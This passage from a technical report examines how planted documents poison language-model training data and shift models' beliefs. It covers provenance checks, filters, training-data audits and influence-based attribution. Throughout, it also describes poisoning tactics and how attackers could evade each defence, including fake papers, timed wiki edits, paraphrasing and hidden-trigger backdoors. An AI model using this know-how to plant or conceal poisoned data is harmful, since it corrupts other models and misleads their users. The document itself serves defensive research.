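Bixonimania offers an unusual chance to measure how planted text changes a model's beliefs, because the date of the first post is known and the word did not exist before it. Researchers could take open models whose training data ended before March 2024 and others whose data ended between then and the *Nature* article in April 2026. They would describe the same symptoms to each model and compare the probabilities it gives to bixonimania and to an allergy. Repeating the test with a second invented disease, whose similar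 name had never been published, would show how much of any change came from the planted text rather than from other differences between the models.

The comparison would be harder for a real hypothesis. Genuine papers on both sides appear while the planted ones circulate, so the odds a model gives the hypothesis may change for good reasons. Separating the effect of the genuine papers from that of the planted ones would require knowing which documents the model had trained on and which of them were planted.

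## Checking where documents come from before training

A developer who records where each document came from can use that record to decide what to train on. This record is the data's provenance, which *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) defines as the data's origin and every change made to the data before training.

### What a provenance record would hold

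A useful record for one document would have at least six fields. For each field, the table gives an attack that the field could expose and one that it would miss.

| Field | Could expose | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source: address, site owner, and whether the text is the page's own or a visitor's comment | Comments planted on other people's pages; an expired domain with a new owner | A site that the attacker has run for years |
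| Author: name, institution, account | Papers by invented people | A false paper by a real researcher |
| Date: the claimed date, and when a registry or crawler first recorded the text | Backdated papers; dozens of papers registered in one week | Papers published slowly over several years |
| Version | A Wikipedia edit timed for a snapshot and soon reverted | An edit that nobody reverts |
| Retraction status, with the date of the last check | A withdrawn paper that survives in copies | A false paper that nobody has retracted |
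| Content hash | A page changed after the dataset's maker listed it; exact copies | Text that was false from the start; reworded copies |

The date field needs two values, because only a comparison between them exposes backdating like that of the fake Zenodo papers.

A content hash is a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, so checking hashes flags harmless changes as well as malicious ones. Carlini and colleagues checked LAION-400M, which lists the addresses of 408 million images, nine months after its release and found that about 183 million of the images had changed noticeably. They looked at a few thousand of the sites involved, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. A developer who rejected every mismatch would have lost almost half the collection without stopping any known attack. Hashes are also useless if nobody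 checks them. Two older collections of face images came with hashes, but nearly all the download tools that other people wrote for them skipped the check.

### Signed records

An attacker who can replace a file may also be able to replace its hash, so some publishers sign the hash. *Sentry* (2025) describes the usual method. The maker of a dataset signs a statement containing its hash, and a public log keeps a copy, so anyone who downloads the dataset can check that it is the one the maker signed. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) extends the idea to training. Its signed record links the finished model's hash to the training code, the settings, and each dataset's version, hash and sampling rule. *Atlas* (2025), a similar system, lets outsiders check the record without seeing the data.

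These signatures would reveal whether someone had replaced files on their way from the dataset's maker to the developer. Like unsigned hashes, they don't protect against text planted before the crawl.

Publishers could instead sign each work when they create it. The C2PA standard does this for photographs and other media by attaching a signed statement, called a manifest, about a file's origin and edits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that manifests are optional and that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them, so a missing manifest is not a sign of tampering. A valid manifest can also contain false statements. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) gives the example of one that credits a human with an AI-generated image. Similarly, a signature on the fake case report of Tin Man syndrome would have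 correctly identified its author without revealing that the patient was fictional.

### Comments and edited pages

Graf and colleagues suggest three checks that use provenance. They did not test any of them, so their study gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

A developer could separate visitors' comments from the rest of the page before filtering, then drop them or judge them on their own. A planted comment would then no longer benefit from the quality of the article above it. The drawback is that the developer would also lose honest comments, some of which correct the article.

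Developers could also compare snapshots of the same page and flag new text from visitors. On its own, this would flag every honest comment posted between two crawls. Comparing snapshots should work better against timed edits to Wikipedia, which saves a snapshot of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. A developer could accept only text that appears in two successive snapshots, because most vandalism would be gone by the second. An attacker would then have to time the same edit twice, which would draw more attention. Genuine new material would reach the corpus a few weeks late.

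The remaining suggestion is to give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. The frequency formula shows when this would help. Suppose an attacker plants eight passages on open pages for each genuine passage that supports a hypothesis, multiplying the hypothesis's odds by nine. If the developer gives open pages a tenth of their normal weight and the genuine passages are elsewhere, the factor falls to 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. If the genuine passages are also on open pages, they lose the same share of their weight and the factor stays at nine. A hypothesis that nobody has attacked would also lose nine tenths of its support if that support came from open pages, while a rival discussed mainly in journals would lose almost none.

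### Filters that look for suspicious text

Removing near-duplicates is already common, but it may not stop planted comments. When Graf and colleagues filtered out duplicate documents, the number of comments that remained did not change. This is expected, because the same comment under two articles belongs to two different documents. Comparing individual passages would have worked better on their planted text, which repeated the same 40 passages many times. But an attacker can easily avoid repetition, as the generated articles in the vaccine experiment showed.

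Other filters look for text that seems unusual or badly written. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones in a set of mathematics problems, then tried to find them using three anomaly detectors and a language model as a judge. Most configurations found none. The best missed most of them and had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples that a filter finds with the share of flagged examples that are actually poisoned. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six defences on fine-tuning data, including cases where the defender fully knew the attack's method and target, and concluded that poisoning can survive such defences.

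In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard quality classifier rated every planted text as low quality, but the researchers had not tried to make those texts look natural. A false claim written in ordinary prose gives such a classifier much less to detect.

In *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for captioned images removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones across 19 poisoned collections. Three competing filters found between 7.4% and 46.9% of the poisoned examples. These rates are probably optimistic for a text corpus, because a filter can check whether a caption matches its picture but has no such check for plain text.

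Even at these rates, almost all the removed documents would be legitimate. In a corpus of 10 million documents with 250 planted ones, the filter would remove 246 of the planted documents and about 540,000 legitimate ones, or about 2,200 for each planted one. Developers could accept losing 5.4% of their text, since ordinary quality filters discard far more. The loss could still distort a prior, depending on which documents are removed.

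### Matching papers against retraction databases

A developer can compare the identifiers and titles of papers with a database of retractions, and drop or label those that match. Matching by identifier can miss a paper reposted on a blog without one. Matching by title catches more copies but can also flag an unretracted paper with a similar title. Neither method catches a review that repeats a retracted finding but hasn't been retracted itself.

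Delay is a bigger problem, since no database could have flagged the second bixonimania preprint in the nearly two years before its withdrawal. Developers who reuse an old crawl should therefore repeat the check before each training run, even if every paper in the crawl passed the first time. Repeating the check would still miss the hoax's blog posts, which had no journal to retract them.

### Forty papers from apparently separate groups

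Suppose one person uses a language model to write forty papers, attributed to forty different groups, reporting that the bridge coating lasts for decades. Five genuine papers already support this conclusion, so by the frequency formula the forty fake papers multiply its odds by 1 + 40/5 = 9, the same factor as in the original example.

At 10,000 tokens each, forty papers would contain about as much text as the 250 shorter documents used to install the gibberish backdoor.

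The forty content hashes all differ and no paper has a retraction, so neither field helps. Other records might reveal the common origin:

- Registration times would show whether most of the papers appeared within a few weeks, whatever dates they claim.
- Publication histories and staff lists would show whether the authors exist.
- The texts might share passages, or cite the same nonexistent papers. This second sign is weaker than it looks, because honest groups that use the same language model may pick up the same invented references.
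- The data might contain the same specimen numbers or identical readings.
- The repository's own logs would show whether one account uploaded the papers. A crawler does not see those logs, so the developer would have to ask for them.

A careful attacker could avoid most of these signs by publishing one paper a month, inventing separate data for each, and paying real researchers to be listed as authors. Nothing in the public record would then connect the papers.

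Suppose the attacker was less careful. The developer finds that 22 of the papers share passages and were registered within the same two weeks, and that eight others contain identical readings. The developer counts each of these groups as one source, which leaves 12 apparent sources, and trains on one paper from each.

| Planted papers in the training text | Factor on the odds that the coating lasts | Posterior probability of early failure |
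|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9.0 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 3.4 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.55 |

The developer has linked three quarters of the papers to others, but the odds are still 3.4 times too high, mostly because ten papers still look unconnected.

Sources can also depend on one another without any fraud. If forty honest laboratories all tested samples from the manufacturer, which sent only its best batches, author records would correctly show forty separate groups. Only a record of where the samples came from would show that the results share a source of error.

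### The cost to minority hypotheses

Counting sources strictly can also penalise a true hypothesis. In 1983, the case for a bacterial cause of stomach ulcers came mainly from two doctors at one hospital in Perth, Australia. A filter that required several independent groups would have removed their work, and a model trained on the remaining text would have been more confident in the wrong explanation. New hypotheses often start with one laboratory, its former students and a few papers that cite each other, so they can look like a small planted campaign.

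An average false-alarm rate can hide this kind of bias. For example, if 50 of 1,000 honest documents support a minority hypothesis and 950 support its rival, a filter that removes 5.4% of each group leaves the odds at 1 to 19. If the filter removes the same total, 54 documents, but 30 of them support the minority hypothesis, that leaves 20 against 926, or odds of about 1 to 46. The filter has then cut the hypothesis's odds by a factor of 2.4, even though nobody was attacking that hypothesis. This is as large as the higher estimate for the effect of Graf and colleagues' planted comments at their lowest poison rate.

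Developers could check whether a filter favours one side of scientific disputes by choosing a set of disputes and counting the documents on each side before and after filtering. If the balance changes, they should read a sample of what the filter removed. Labelling doubtful documents instead of deleting them, as contextualization would, avoids some of the loss, but only for a system that can use the labels.

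### Proving which data went into a model

A clean corpus doesn't reassure outsiders if the developer might have trained the model on something else. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines the problem of proving to an auditor which data produced a model. In the paper's method, the developer gives the auditor the data, the code and settings, and copies of the model saved during training.

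The developer must first compute a random seed from the hashes of all the documents. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing one character in any document would produce a completely different order, so the developer cannot easily invent another dataset afterwards that fits the same saved copies.

Models briefly overfit to text they were just trained on, so each saved copy should be unusually good at predicting documents from the latest stretch of training. The auditor then checks for this pattern. If a stretch looks suspicious, the auditor can repeat that part of the training and compare the results. In experiments with a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the new tests needed only 1% of the documents. Choi and colleagues estimate that the tests use 1.3% as much computing as training, not counting repeated stretches.

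The overfitting test cannot find undeclared documents, because the auditor doesn't have them to test. Repeating a stretch of training can reveal them if the auditor picks the right stretch. In one experiment, the researchers added 5% undeclared computer code to one of 18 stretches, which left a visible jump in the model's parameters. The added code came to about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times as much text as the 250 backdoor documents contained. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and so cannot detect inserted backdoors.

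*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that can detect much smaller additions. The system records a fingerprint of the model and the data at every update, and repeats a random 1% of the updates to check them. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it almost always detected text that had been added, removed or substituted in the amounts that poisoning attacks have needed. Training took at most 19% longer. An auditor can also check whether a particular document was used in training.

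Checking 1% of updates can be enough. If 250 undeclared documents fall in 250 different updates, the chance of checking at least one of those updates is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. If a developer put them all in five updates, the chance would be only about 5%. The experiments did not test this, because they spread the additions evenly. But concentrating the documents may weaken the attack, since Souly and colleagues needed more planted examples when many fell in the same batch.

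Both methods require the developer to reveal something to the auditor, or to run the auditor's software during training. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to a dataset and a model and later answers an auditor's questions about them. *ZKPROV* (2025) would attach to each of a model's answers a proof that the model had been trained on a dataset approved by some authority.

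Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider that proving the whole training of a large language model this way would take far too much computation. They instead have the developer commit to a finished model, after which the auditor chooses some texts and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof gives no information about the training data, but it could help an auditor check a prior by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to texts stating two rival hypotheses, without seeing the model's parameters.

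All these proofs are designed to catch dishonest developers. If an honest developer unknowingly collects planted text, that text is part of the declared data and the proof will still be valid. The proof becomes useful once someone identifies a planted document and wants to know which models were trained on it.

### What developers disclose

Few developers offer anything close to proof of where their training data came from. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers the main datasets, the crawlers used and the period of collection. It also covers the domain names in the top 10% by amount of content taken from them, with a lower requirement for small companies. Developers need not reveal the exact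 mix of sources or list individual works, and regulators will not check whether a particular work was used. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The duty to publish summaries of training content took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to publish them for models released before the duty began. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. Enforcement began on 2 August, and the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

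More summaries have appeared since, but most contain little that would help trace planted text. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reports that most developers did not say which version of Common Crawl they used. None named the specific websites they crawled, although the template asks for them. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now has 80 summaries and 46 models for which the lab could find none. It gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and two models from the small developer Pleias an A+ for both.

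Even a complete summary would not expose most of the attacks described here. A comment planted on a newspaper's website would appear under the newspaper's domain, and a fake paper on Zenodo under Zenodo's. An obscure site set up for the attack would probably fall outside the top 10%.

Open corpora such as Dolma reveal much more because anyone can search the documents, as Jia and colleagues did for disputed medical claims. Graf and colleagues warn that this openness also helps attackers, who can see which sources a developer uses and test their text against the published filters before posting it.

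## Tracing a model's prior back to its training documents

If planted text has already passed a developer's filters, an investigator who has both the finished model and its training corpus can try to trace the model's prior back to specific documents. Data attribution means estimating which training documents caused a model to produce a given output or probability. An exact answer requires retraining the model, so researchers have developed estimates that need less computation. These sometimes find planted documents, but they measure only a document's effect, so they can't establish its author's intent.

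### The log-odds to be explained

Take a system that scores hypotheses by their text probability. Let s₁ be the sentence "this coating lasts for decades" and s₂ the sentence "this coating fails after ten years". The quantity to explain is the log-odds

φ = ln P(s₁) − ln P(s₂)

Prior odds of 1 to 1 give φ = 0, and odds of 9 to 1 for s₁ give φ = 2.2 nats. A document about bridge maintenance may raise the probability of both sentences because it uses the same vocabulary, and subtracting their log probabilities cancels that shared effect. Since a sentence's probability depends on its wording, an investigator should average φ over several paraphrases of each hypothesis.

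When a system asks the model for a verdict, as AutoDiscovery does, φ can be the log of the ratio between the model's probabilities for "true" and "false" as the next word. A count of thirty answers would not work, because influence functions need a quantity that changes smoothly with the model's parameters.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how φ would change if the developer had trained the model without one document, z. The derivation has four steps.

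1. Training adjusts the parameters to minimise the average loss over n documents. A document's loss, L, is minus the logarithm of its text probability. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss (its slope with respect to each parameter) is zero.
2. Leaving out z removes its 1/n share of the average. The slope at the old parameters is then no longer zero, so the minimum moves.
3. The distance it moves depends on how sharply the loss curves around the minimum, which a matrix called the Hessian, H, describes. For a small change, the parameters move by about (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of z's own loss.
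4. Multiplying this movement by the gradient of φ gives the change in the log-odds:

change in φ ≈ (1/n) ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A negative result means removing z would lower φ, so z was supporting s₁. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) use almost the same quantity in *Under the Influence*. Their "influence contrast" is a document's influence on a correct statement minus its influence on an incorrect one.

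The formula assumes that training reached a true minimum, which rarely happens with neural networks. The usual corrections slightly change what the formula estimates. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) explains that the corrected estimate describes how the model would respond to a document while staying close to its current predictions and parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which is too many to compute, so each method uses a simpler approximation. Chance differences between training runs can also be larger than the effect of one document.

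In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply the approach to language models with 810 million parameters or more. They checked their estimates against the repaired quantity, not against actual retraining. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) made the harder comparison with actual retraining on a small scale. They fine-tuned GPT-2 400 times and measured how well four methods predicted the differences between the resulting models.

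| Method | What it uses | Correlation with actual retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Several saved copies of the model | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC is nearly exact because it calculates each document's effect through every step of training. It needs the intermediate states of the training run, so an outsider with only the finished model cannot use it for pretraining. The methods an outsider could use were much less accurate.

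### Adding up many small effects

A planted campaign may consist of many documents that each have a tiny effect. An investigator would then want to add up the documents' estimated effects by source, such as an author, a website or a group of papers that share passages. Random errors partly cancel in a sum. If the noise in each estimate is five times the true effect, one document's effect is undetectable, but the total for 250 documents is about three standard deviations from zero. This holds only if the errors are independent, and similar documents may produce similar errors.

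The sum can also be far too small. The forty fake papers added to five genuine ones raised the odds for the coating ninefold. If a very simple model has φ as its only parameter and learns to match how often each claim appears, the influence formula gives each supporting paper an effect of 1/45, or 0.022 nats, which is almost exactly right for removing one paper.

These estimates add up to 0.89 nats for the forty fake papers, a factor of 2.4, but removing all forty would lower φ by 2.2 nats, a factor of nine. The sum is too low because each estimate assumes that the other 44 papers stay in place. With *a* genuine papers and *m* fake ones, the sum is *m*/(*a* + *m*) nats, which is always below 1. In this model, adding up influence scores would therefore never attribute more than a factor of 2.7 to a campaign, however large it was.

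Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that their software's methods assume the effects of separate documents add up. An investigator can use the sum to decide which sources to examine first, but it is not a reliable measure of how far a campaign moved the prior. Grouping documents by source also requires provenance records, and forty invented authors would look like forty separate sources, each with a negligible effect.

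### Retraining without a source

The direct test is to retrain the model without the suspected source and compare φ. The difference measures the combined effect of the source's documents, so their separate effects don't have to be added up. The second model should differ from the first only in its data. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) illustrates the necessary controls with models that make predictions from tables. The researchers retrained from scratch with the same architecture and number of updates, and added nothing to replace the removed material. Several runs with different random seeds would show how much φ varies by chance.

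Each test takes as much computation as training the original model, so testing 100 sources separately would require training 100 more models. If one source caused most of the change, an investigator could instead remove half of the remaining candidates in each run and find it in about seven runs. *GUDA* (2026) describes a method for image generators that takes less computation because it makes the existing model unlearn a group of training examples instead of training a new one. Developers could also retrain a much smaller model on the same corpus, but planted text may affect it differently.

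Removing all the text that states a fact may not remove a model's belief in it. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one part, unless that part was very common. On one corpus, the model trained on the full text had learned roughly 113 of the facts with enough support in the text, and the retrained model lost only 52 of them. On Wikipedia, the retrained model lost 261 of roughly 660.

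The models may have inferred the remaining facts from related text, guessed them from common answers, or learned them from wordings the filter missed. A planted claim could survive in the same ways, so a small change in φ after retraining does not prove the source was harmless. Removing text about one fact can also change answers about another. After the researchers removed sentences about Warsaw, a model correctly chose Prague as the Czech capital, apparently because Warsaw had become a less likely answer.

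### Searching a pretraining corpus

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) developed TrackStar to make influence estimates practical for a whole corpus. They tested it on an 8-billion-parameter model and its 365 million training passages (160 billion tokens).

TrackStar computes a gradient for each passage, reduces the influence of parameters whose gradients are usually large, and compresses the result to 65,536 numbers. It also reduces the weight of patterns common to all the questions, such as their template, and scales every gradient to the same length. A passage's score is the similarity between its gradient and the gradient of the model's answer. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes. At the same rate, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would need about 5,400 terabytes.

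TrackStar scales all gradients to the same length. This stops long, irrelevant passages from dominating the results but discards the size of each effect. TrackStar scores can therefore rank documents, but they do not add up to a change in log-odds.

TrackStar ranked a passage stating the answer in its top ten for 51.5% of factual questions. BM25, a standard search method that matches words and ignores the model, did so for 84.5%. But when Chang and colleagues trained the model for one more step on each retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's. The passages that most affected the model often did not state the fact. For example, TrackStar's top result for the claim that the Munich Symphony Orchestra came from Germany was a passage about a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra.

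An investigator should therefore use both word matching, which is better at finding documents that state a hypothesis, and influence estimates, which may find others that raise its probability indirectly. Both can miss planted text. Chang and colleagues suggest that the gradients of facts learned early in training may have faded by the end, which would hide documents that influenced the model earlier.

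*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) matches exact wording on a much larger scale. It searches all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train an open model and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. It uses an alphabetically sorted index of every position in the text to find the longest match for any phrase with very few lookups. It keeps the longest and rarest matches and retrieves up to ten documents for each.

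If more than ten documents contain a phrase, the system shows a random ten, so a user may see only part of a poisoning campaign. Liu and colleagues caution against treating a match as a cause of the answer. Common claims appear in many documents that may have had little effect on the model.

Paraphrasing is a more serious problem for exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. For passages longer than 15 tokens, each new name broke up the match, and the true source no longer ranked first. Planted articles that word the same claim differently should be similarly hard to find.

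*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) estimates a document's influence on a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a concept, instead of its influence on one sentence. In tests with fine-tuning data that made models behave badly, removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the behaviour. A simplified version of the method was about 20 times faster. If researchers could find a direction that represents "this coating is durable", they could use it to search for many wordings of that claim at once.

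### Recovering documents that researchers planted

The best evidence that attribution can expose a campaign comes from experiments in which researchers know which documents caused a belief. They can then judge an attribution method by its recall, the share of those documents it finds, and its precision, the share of its results that are correct.

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) altered documents to state false facts, for example by replacing Microsoft with Google. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a method that compares gradients placed 63% of the relevant documents in its top 50, while the keyword-search method BM25 placed 31%. The first correct document was nearly always at or near the top of the list. Finding one planted document was thus much easier than finding all of them, but one is still useful if it leads an investigator to an author who also wrote the others.

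Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, studied what happens when more documents state the same fact. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so the model could have learned them only from the researchers' documents. When N documents stated a fact, they checked how many of those documents were among the top N results, which makes precision and recall equal.

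A gradient method called TRAK found about 90% of the documents when there was one per fact, but fewer than 10% when there were 50. The share found by another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. TRAK found almost none of the documents when the researchers added irrelevant ones written in the same format as the questions.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the way these methods calculate gradients. When a model predicts a word with probability p, the gradient of the usual loss is proportional to 1 − p. At a probability of 0.99, only 1% of the signal remains, so the words that state a well-learned fact contribute little to the gradient. The researchers removed this factor by using the log-odds of each word against all other words. They also averaged only the ten highest-scoring words in each document, because the rest diluted the result.

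In a test with 50 facts, 50 documents per fact and as many irrelevant documents, the two changes raised one simple method's recall from 1% to 100%. The gains were smaller elsewhere, but averaged between 35 and 72 percentage points across six methods. Using log-odds also helped on an existing benchmark, where removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retraining the model lowered factual accuracy by 40% instead of 8%.

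This is the most encouraging result for tracing a planted campaign, but the search covered only about 5,000 documents. A false-alarm rate of one in a million would probably flag no unrelated documents in a search that small, but would flag about 3,200 in a corpus of 3.2 billion. The test was also limited to facts the model learned in fine-tuning and to single-token answers.

Results from pretraining are weaker. When Sindlinger and colleagues searched for the sentences that taught their models a fact, at most 35% of the top ten results mentioned both parts of the fact. On Wikipedia, at most 26% did. Many of the other results mentioned only one part, such as the fragment "Buenos Aires, October 23."

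Some defences assume that poisoned examples stand out because they have unusually large effects. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses this assumption to find fine-tuning examples that pair a positive document with a negative summary. The assumption is reasonable in that case because the poisoned examples contradict the clean ones, but planted articles that agree with genuine papers would not stand out in this way.

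Tracing is easier when a chatbot finds planted text by searching, because the suspicious documents are already in the prompt and there are only a few to examine. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reports detection rates above 90% for nearly all the models tested.

### Planted text that never states the claim

An attacker may be able to change a model's answer without stating that answer in any document. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz and colleagues trained models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training text. They started with random words and adjusted them until training on them would move the parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the secret prompt and response. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough, and it did not noticeably change the models'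 benchmark scores.

*Winter Soldier* planted arbitrary secret phrases in a model without including them in the training corpus, so searching the corpus for them would find nothing. Gradient methods should do better, because they measure how similar the gradients of two texts are, and the researchers chose their poisoned text to have a gradient similar to the secret's. But an investigator would have to know the secret to calculate its gradient. This is less of an obstacle for a scientific hypothesis, because anyone who doubts the prior already knows which statements to test. Since the planted phrases were arbitrary, the paper does not show that the technique can shift a belief.

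Subliminal learning is a related effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. In the basic experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers instruct one model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a second model on those numbers, and its outputs sometimes favor cats too. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. If this is right, the effect should be less of a concern in pretraining, which normally updates all the parameters.

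In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) introduced SALVE, a method for finding out what a model would learn from such a dataset. It searches for a readable instruction that would have led a model to produce the data. In the standard experiment, it reliably recovered instructions that named the hidden trait. SALVE could help investigators work out which hypothesis a suspicious batch of documents promotes. But it recovers traits of a model that generated the data, so it may not work on text from many human authors.

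### Honest evidence also ranks high

Attribution ranks documents by how much they raised the prior probability of a hypothesis, which genuine evidence should also raise. In the simple model of the coating, each of the five honest papers has the same score as each of the forty fakes. An investigator who deleted all the highest-ranking papers would remove all the genuine support along with the attack.

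Jiao and colleagues found a similar problem when they used attribution to look for unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. They scored each method on a combination of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. A method that compares a model's internal representations scored 0.99 in the largest model, but its score fell to 0.59 when they added safe answers to similar requests. WildGuard, a classifier that assesses the content directly, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. No equivalent classifier can identify dishonest papers about an open scientific question, because their claims may be as plausible as those in honest papers.

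High-ranking documents are therefore candidates for investigation. Investigators may learn from provenance records that some have invented authors, and from contacting laboratories that others report experiments that never took place. Attribution makes this work manageable by reducing a huge corpus to a short list. Sindlinger and colleagues mention that it also creates a risk that people will use influence scores to make harmful removal requests. A company could demand the removal of the studies that did most to lower a model's opinion of its product.

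### Comparing the prior with other models and with experts

People without access to the training data can compare the same log-odds across several models. Suppose five models give values of φ for the coating between −0.5 and 0.5, and a sixth gives 2.2. The sixth model's prior is worth investigating, although a difference in its training or in how it handles the wording could also explain the result. Smaller shifts would be hard to notice. For planted product comparisons at the lowest poison rate, the rough estimates correspond to shifts of only 0.3 to 0.9 nats, which could be within the normal variation between models.

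This check works best if the models have different training data. Many developers use Common Crawl, so a comment planted there could make all six models agree. Comparing models with different cutoff dates avoids part of this problem, because text published in 2026 cannot affect a model whose data ended in 2025. If φ jumps between two versions, investigators can look for documents published between their cutoff dates. Genuine discoveries also cause jumps, so investigators would still have to examine what caused this one.

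A research group could also compare the model's prior with experts' estimates by asking several coating engineers for their probabilities before showing them the model's. If all the engineers put the chance of early failure between 40% and 70% and the model puts it at 10%, the group should find out why. But the engineers may have read the same planted papers, and on open questions their estimates may vary so much that the model's falls within their range. Disagreement is also poor evidence of tampering when the experts are wrong. In 1983, for example, most doctors would have been suspicious of a high prior that bacteria cause stomach ulcers.

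### Reporting the posterior under other priors

A research system can show how much its conclusion depends on the prior by repeating the calculation with several priors. The table shows the results for the coating. The last column adds the inspection of the eleven-year-old bridge, whose condition was twenty times as probable under the early-failure hypothesis.

| Prior odds that the coating lasts | Probability of early failure after one-year tests | After also inspecting the old bridge |
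|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.92 | 0.995 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

After the one-year tests, the answer depends almost entirely on the prior. After the inspection, early failure is the more probable outcome in three of the four rows. A report can also give the prior odds at which the conclusion changes, which are 1.2 to 1 in favour of the coating after the one-year tests and 24 to 1 after the inspection. A reader can then judge whether tampering could plausibly have shifted the prior that far.

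The report should also vary the priors within each hypothesis. The Bayes factor for early failure can range from 0.6 to 1.8 depending on how the system weights seepage against embrittlement, so the same readings can count for or against early failure. Readers also need the list of hypotheses considered, so they can check whether one is missing.

### Testing for conflict between the prior and the data

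In 2006, the statisticians Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov proposed a test for whether data contradict a prior. The analyst first summarises the data in a statistic, T, that keeps all the information relevant to the hypotheses. Each value of T has a prior predictive probability:

m(t) = Σ P(h) P(t|h)

The test then calculates the probability, under this distribution, of getting a value no more probable than the observed one. A very small probability, such as one below 0.05, indicates a conflict.

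To apply this to the coating, we can treat the first year's results as one normally distributed reading. As before, the values expected under the two hypotheses differ by about a third of a standard deviation. A Bayes factor of 1.2 in favour of early failure corresponds to a reading 0.73 standard deviations from the value expected if the coating lasts.

| Prior | Probability of early failure after the test | Result of the conflict test |
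|---|---|---|
| Certain that the coating lasts | 0 | 0.46 |
| 9 to 1 that it lasts | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Even | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 9 to 1 that it fails early | 0.92 | 0.66 |

None of the results is close to 0.05, so the test would not flag either tampered prior. Even a prior of 1 that the coating lasts would pass, because the reading is quite ordinary under that hypothesis.

The conflict test can miss the tampering even when there are enough data to offset it. Suppose 44 further readings have exactly the average that early failure predicts. They offset the ninefold tampering and return the probability of early failure to 0.55. But the conflict test, applied to those 44 readings with the tampered prior of 9 to 1, gives about 0.10, which still raises no alarm.

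The test is more useful when a system takes a narrow prior for a numerical quantity from a language model. Suppose the prior for an effect has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and an experiment measures 0.5 with a standard error of 0.4. The measurement is three standard deviations from the value expected under the prior, so the test gives 0.003. The posterior mean is 1.46, closer to the prior mean than to the measurement, and a researcher who saw only that number might not notice the disagreement. The test cannot distinguish between planted text, an overconfident model, a faulty experiment and a real discovery, but the warning would be justified in each case.
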